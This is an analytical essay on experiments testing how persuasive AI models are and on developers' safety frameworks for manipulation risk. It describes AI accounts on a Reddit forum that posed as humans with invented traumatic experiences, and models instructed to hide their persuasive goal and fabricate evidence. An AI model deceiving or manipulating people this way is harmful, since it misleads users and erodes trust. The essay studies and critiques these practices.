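The main argument for the experiment is that it was realistic. Forum members were unpaid, discussed opinions they had chosen themselves, and didn't know that anyone was studying them. Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also behave unethically.

The people who bore the risk had no chance to refuse it. Someone who had survived abuse might have confided in an account that falsely claimed the same experience. In the personalised group, a model also inferred people's ethnicity and politics from their past comments. The damage may extend to the whole forum, which depends on members believing that they are arguing with people.

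Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but still want researchers to run experiments that serve the public. The forum study could have been much more open. One reader of Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested asking members to consent to the general kind of deception without revealing the details. The moderators could have announced that AI accounts might join discussions at some point in the next year, and let people opt out. Members would probably have become more suspicious, but the researchers could have estimated this effect by comparing the delta rate of human comments before and after the announcement.

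The experiment was also less realistic than it seems. People post on r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own opinions, but few voters or fraud victims seek out such arguments. A researcher checked every comment for harm, so they were more restrained than a criminal's would be.

### What the unpublished result can support

Random assignment makes the comparisons among the three AI groups fair. Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points to the share of successful replies, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so its effect remains unclear. Training on successful comments appeared to roughly halve the success rate, but those replies all came from one model, while the other two groups drew on three, so the training may not be the only cause.

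The comparison with human members, which attracted the most attention, was not randomised. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, while each of the model's replies was selected from 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their accounts with experienced members with at least 30 deltas each. The generic replies still did better than about 96% of these members.

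The researchers also discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the success rates, but it couldn't account for the whole difference between the AI accounts and humans. Even if no reply to a deleted post had earned a delta, the AI accounts would have succeeded about 6.6% of the time, still more than twice the human rate, assuming that the three groups were similar in size.

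The Zurich team's accounts ranked in the 98th percentile among forum members, while GPT-4o ranked in the 78th in OpenAI's test on the same forum's posts. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap does not support Linch's inference that laboratory tests understate what models can do. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared its accounts' average success with each member's average. Averages vary less than single replies, so the same advantage produces a higher percentile. If members' averages vary half as much as single replies do, a model that scores 78% on OpenAI's measure would score nearly 99% on the Zurich measure.

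A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The summary doesn't mention the false identities either, so how much they contributed is unknown. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI replies could pass as human on this forum and win deltas more often than most members' replies. It doesn't measure the persuasive effect in percentage points and provides little evidence about an upper limit. Nobody outside the team can reanalyse the data.

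### Consent when the purpose is hidden

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on tens of thousands of people, all of whom consented after reading a form which explained that they might talk with an AI model. Three bodies reviewed the research: an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee on human subjects.

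Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns of conversation without losing it. Otherwise, people who needed the money might have felt unable to leave a conversation they disliked. The fixed fee also makes the results more believable, since a bonus for agreeing with the model would have paid people to say they had changed their minds.

The study still withheld some information from participants, since it instructed the models, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Ethics codes in psychology usually allow researchers to withhold a study's purpose if the study depends on it, the risk is low and participants learn the truth afterwards. Someone who knows from the start that a model will try to persuade them may distort the result by resisting harder or by changing their answer to be helpful.

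Telling participants something false is harder to justify than withholding a study's purpose. In the second experiment, 1,840 people talked with a model instructed to play an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence. The scientific purpose of this arm was to test whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

Most of the falsehoods probably came from outside the arm designed to test lying. The storytelling instruction asked models to describe a person they had recently spoken to online. A model has no such acquaintance, so it almost certainly had to invent one. About 9,700 conversations used this instruction, five times as many as in the arm designed to test lying. Across all the experiments, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated about 89,000 claims as inaccurate, or roughly one per conversation. An ethics committee that reviews only the arm labelled as deceptive will therefore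 miss most of the false statements that participants read.

The topic affects how much harm a false claim can do. The researchers removed issues they considered inappropriate from their list but kept contentious ones such as asylum and drug policy. In the later experiments, about 100 people discussed each issue, far too few to influence British politics. The main risk was to individuals, who might remember an invented statistic and repeat it. A false claim about a medicine could do more damage, even if only one person believed it.

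### Whether a debrief undoes a changed belief

After the final ratings, all participants read a debrief. It explained that the study was about political persuasion by AI, warned that language models can be inaccurate, and encouraged participants to reflect on why their views had changed. They could also withdraw their answers. The debrief text in the study's supplement doesn't correct any specific claim or mention that some models had instructions to lie.

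The debrief didn't return participants to their original opinions. When the researchers surveyed them again a month later, more than a third of the conversations' effect remained. Everyone had received a debrief, so we can't tell how much larger the effect would have been without one.

It may be acceptable for participants to leave a study with changed views when the argument was honest, because people are entitled to keep a view they now have good reasons to hold. It is a problem when the evidence was invented. The psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed in 1975 that a simple correction may not be enough. They gave people false scores on a task, then revealed that the scores had been random. The participants' opinions of their own ability continued to reflect the false scores. A fuller debrief, which explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them,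 mostly removed the effect.

A conversation can also work as a debrief. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for conspiracy theories, a second conversation correcting the claims reversed the beliefs that the first had created. This is encouraging, but those participants received a detailed correction soon after hearing the false claims, which is much stronger than a paragraph saying that AI can make mistakes.

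A team could now give each participant a personal correction. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to analyse their data, and a team could run the same tool as soon as a conversation ends, so that the debrief lists each false claim next to the correct information. To test this, the team could give half the participants the personal correction and half the general debrief, measure everyone's opinion a week later, and then send the correction to those who hadn't received it. Measuring the false claims' remaining effect to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,700 people per group, assuming the same 15-point spread as in the library example.

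### How ethical limits affect the estimates

Experiments that require informed consent tend to underestimate what an unscrupulous actor could achieve with a persuasive model. A model may be less persuasive if it must not threaten people, pose as their friend or spend months gaining their trust. Romance fraudsters, for instance, often talk to a victim for weeks before asking for money. Researchers can't fully reproduce this with informed participants, because people who know that a relationship is part of a study will treat it differently.

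How much experiments without deception underestimate a model's persuasiveness depends on the tactic. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, permission to fabricate evidence didn't make a model more persuasive, so banning fabrication may reduce the measured effect very little. Telling the model to use stories worked slightly worse than simply asking it to persuade, but those stories were about the model's invented acquaintances, and participants knew it might be an AI. The accounts on Reddit claimed painful experiences as their own, and members had no reason to think they were talking to a machine. No experiment has shown how much more persuasive that kind of lie is.

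Consent can also raise estimates of persuasiveness. Participants have agreed to listen, and they may trust their conversation partner more because a university approved the study. In ordinary life, many people would ignore the same message. An experiment with consenting participants may therefore overestimate the effect of a typical message and still underestimate what a determined fraudster could do to one victim.

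Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by testing the missing tactics one at a time, starting with the mildest. For example, participants could agree in advance that their conversation partner might lie about its identity. Half would talk with a model that presents itself as an AI, and half with one that claims relevant personal experience. A later study could compare the effect of one conversation with that of five spread over a month. If each new tactic added less than the one before, the limit would probably not be far above the measured effects. Threats would remain off-limits, so researchers could estimate their effect only from records of real crimes.

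### Harmless topics, invented issues and simulated people

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a topic on which a changed opinion does no harm. The control groups in the 2025 experiments chatted about subjects such as cats, dogs, homework and office work, and a model could try to persuade people that cats make better pets. But many people will be easy to persuade on such a question because they don't care about the answer. A large effect on opinions about cats is therefore weak evidence of how far the same model could move opinions on abortion, or persuade someone to hand over their savings.

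Researchers can allow more deception when the issue is invented. The library team could describe a fictional town, let a model lie about its library's visitor numbers, and reveal afterwards that the town doesn't exist. Participants would leave with few false beliefs about the real world. However, they couldn't check claims about an invented town or compare them with their own experience, so the experiment would probably overestimate how persuasive lies are in a real debate.

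Simulated audiences remove the risk to participants, but they are less accurate than human ones because some respond to lies and repetition in ways that people may not. A simulation can show which deceptive tactics a model learns when researchers reward it for persuasion, but not how well those tactics work on people.

Combining these methods would be more useful than using any one alone. Researchers could use simulations to find deceptive tactics that a model tends to adopt, test them on people with an invented issue, and compare the result with the effect of honest arguments on both that issue and a real one. If honest arguments moved people twice as far on the invented issue as on the real one, researchers would probably need to roughly halve the measured effect of the lies to estimate their effect on a real issue.

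### What researchers should publish

Published prompts help other researchers check a result. Hackenburg and colleagues printed all their instructions, including the one telling the model to lie. Chen, Kalla and Le could therefore test the same instruction to use facts on newer models, and they found that it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. Publishing that instruction carried little risk, since a campaign could easily have thought of asking a model for facts. There would be a stronger case for keeping an instruction secret if it was unusual, took a long search to find, and made a model far more persuasive.

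A reward model would save a persuader more work. Researchers trained the one in the 2025 experiments on 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, participants' pay for that many conversations would be about £100,000, and anyone who obtained the reward model could avoid that expense. It would help most with small open models, which gained the most from it in those experiments. The researchers trained it through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI can control access to it. An open model trained to persuade is riskier to release, because its creators can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

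Conversation logs also raise a privacy problem, because people explain their political views and may mention their job, health or family. Hackenburg and colleagues released aggregated data and analysis code but withheld the raw conversations for this reason. Withholding the logs makes it harder for outsiders to count the factual claims again or look for other explanations of why people changed their minds, but it also keeps the logs from anyone who wants to train a more persuasive model.

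That second use is realistic. Dalmiere and colleagues trained their persuaders on arguments and ratings that Anthropic had published, and a campaign could do the same. Researchers can limit this risk by giving raw conversations only to approved teams who agree not to share them or train persuaders on them. Such agreements are hard to enforce, so they suit a few dozen research groups better than the general public.

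Withholding results doesn't necessarily stop people from using them. The Zurich team revoked access to its summary, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy, and writers such as Linch still cite the success rates. Readers now have striking numbers without the data needed to check them. If the university had allowed publication of the full methods, including how often the accounts used false identities, readers could have judged the numbers more easily, but publication might also have rewarded the researchers for breaking the rules. An independent reanalysis that gave them no publication credit could have avoided much of this conflict.

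### Persuasion in OpenAI's frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks describe which risks they test for and what they do when a model becomes too dangerous. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion, and reserved its highest risk level, "Critical", for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The largest effect in the 2025 experiments, about 16 points, is far below that level.

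OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked risks and didn't include it among its "research categories" either. These categories cover possible severe risks that OpenAI is still studying, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI excluded persuasion on the grounds that it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds this unconvincing and argues that persuasion should at least be a research category.

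Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, objected instead that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Testing fine-tuned models for persuasiveness would be valuable because further training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

Persuasion reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It treats the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) in much more detail, with three tiers of increasing capability and examples for each, but sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory.

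OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. This view is reasonable because the harm depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches, which no laboratory test can measure, and OpenAI can see some of the accounts that misuse its products. But it can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers, and a record of the messages a campaign generated doesn't show whether anyone believed them. A developer needs both methods, because monitoring can help estimate how many people a campaign reaches, while experiments estimate the effect on each person reached.

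OpenAI's position may change again. In August 2026, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Google's threshold and the European code

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Additional harm is judged against a world without generative AI, so the contests against human persuaders are relevant. But a model that is no more persuasive than a skilled canvasser could still add to the harm by being far cheaper.

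Most experiments in this field would not show whether a model had reached this threshold, because they measure opinions after one conversation about a matter with low stakes for the participant. The petition and donation experiments also measure behaviour, but the actions were easy or cost at most a pound. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the threshold alongside the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, which measured both beliefs and behaviour and ended with a debrief. This study comes closer to the definition, although ethical limits prevent researchers from creating high stakes, such as by trying to talk people out of medical treatment they need, even with participants' consent.

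Google assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first public release. It uses "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert level below each threshold, so that it can respond before a model becomes dangerous. A model that reaches a threshold needs a documented safety case before release. But Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how many points of persuasive effect would trigger an alert.

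The European Commission's code of practice is concerned with harmful manipulation that strategically distorts beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers, especially through long conversations and influence that people can't easily detect. The table compares the provisions of the four documents.

| Document | Place of persuasion or manipulation | Main evidence |
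|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Not tracked | None required |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed as a systemic risk, without tiers | Mostly monitoring after release |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Exploratory threshold | Evaluations before release, then monitoring |
| European code of practice | One of four named risks | Evaluations that match the effort of likely misusers, plus monitoring |

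The European requirement is the hardest to meet, because likely misusers may lie about their identity and target vulnerable people. A developer can match the misusers' prompts, training and number of candidates, but not their willingness to harm the people they talk to. Under OpenAI's governance framework, any single attempt at elicitation counts as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is the right way to read a persuasion test. If a test with consenting participants finds an effect of 16 points and a regulator's limit is 20, the model hasn't passed until the developer can explain why deception, false identities and repeated contact would add less than 4 points.
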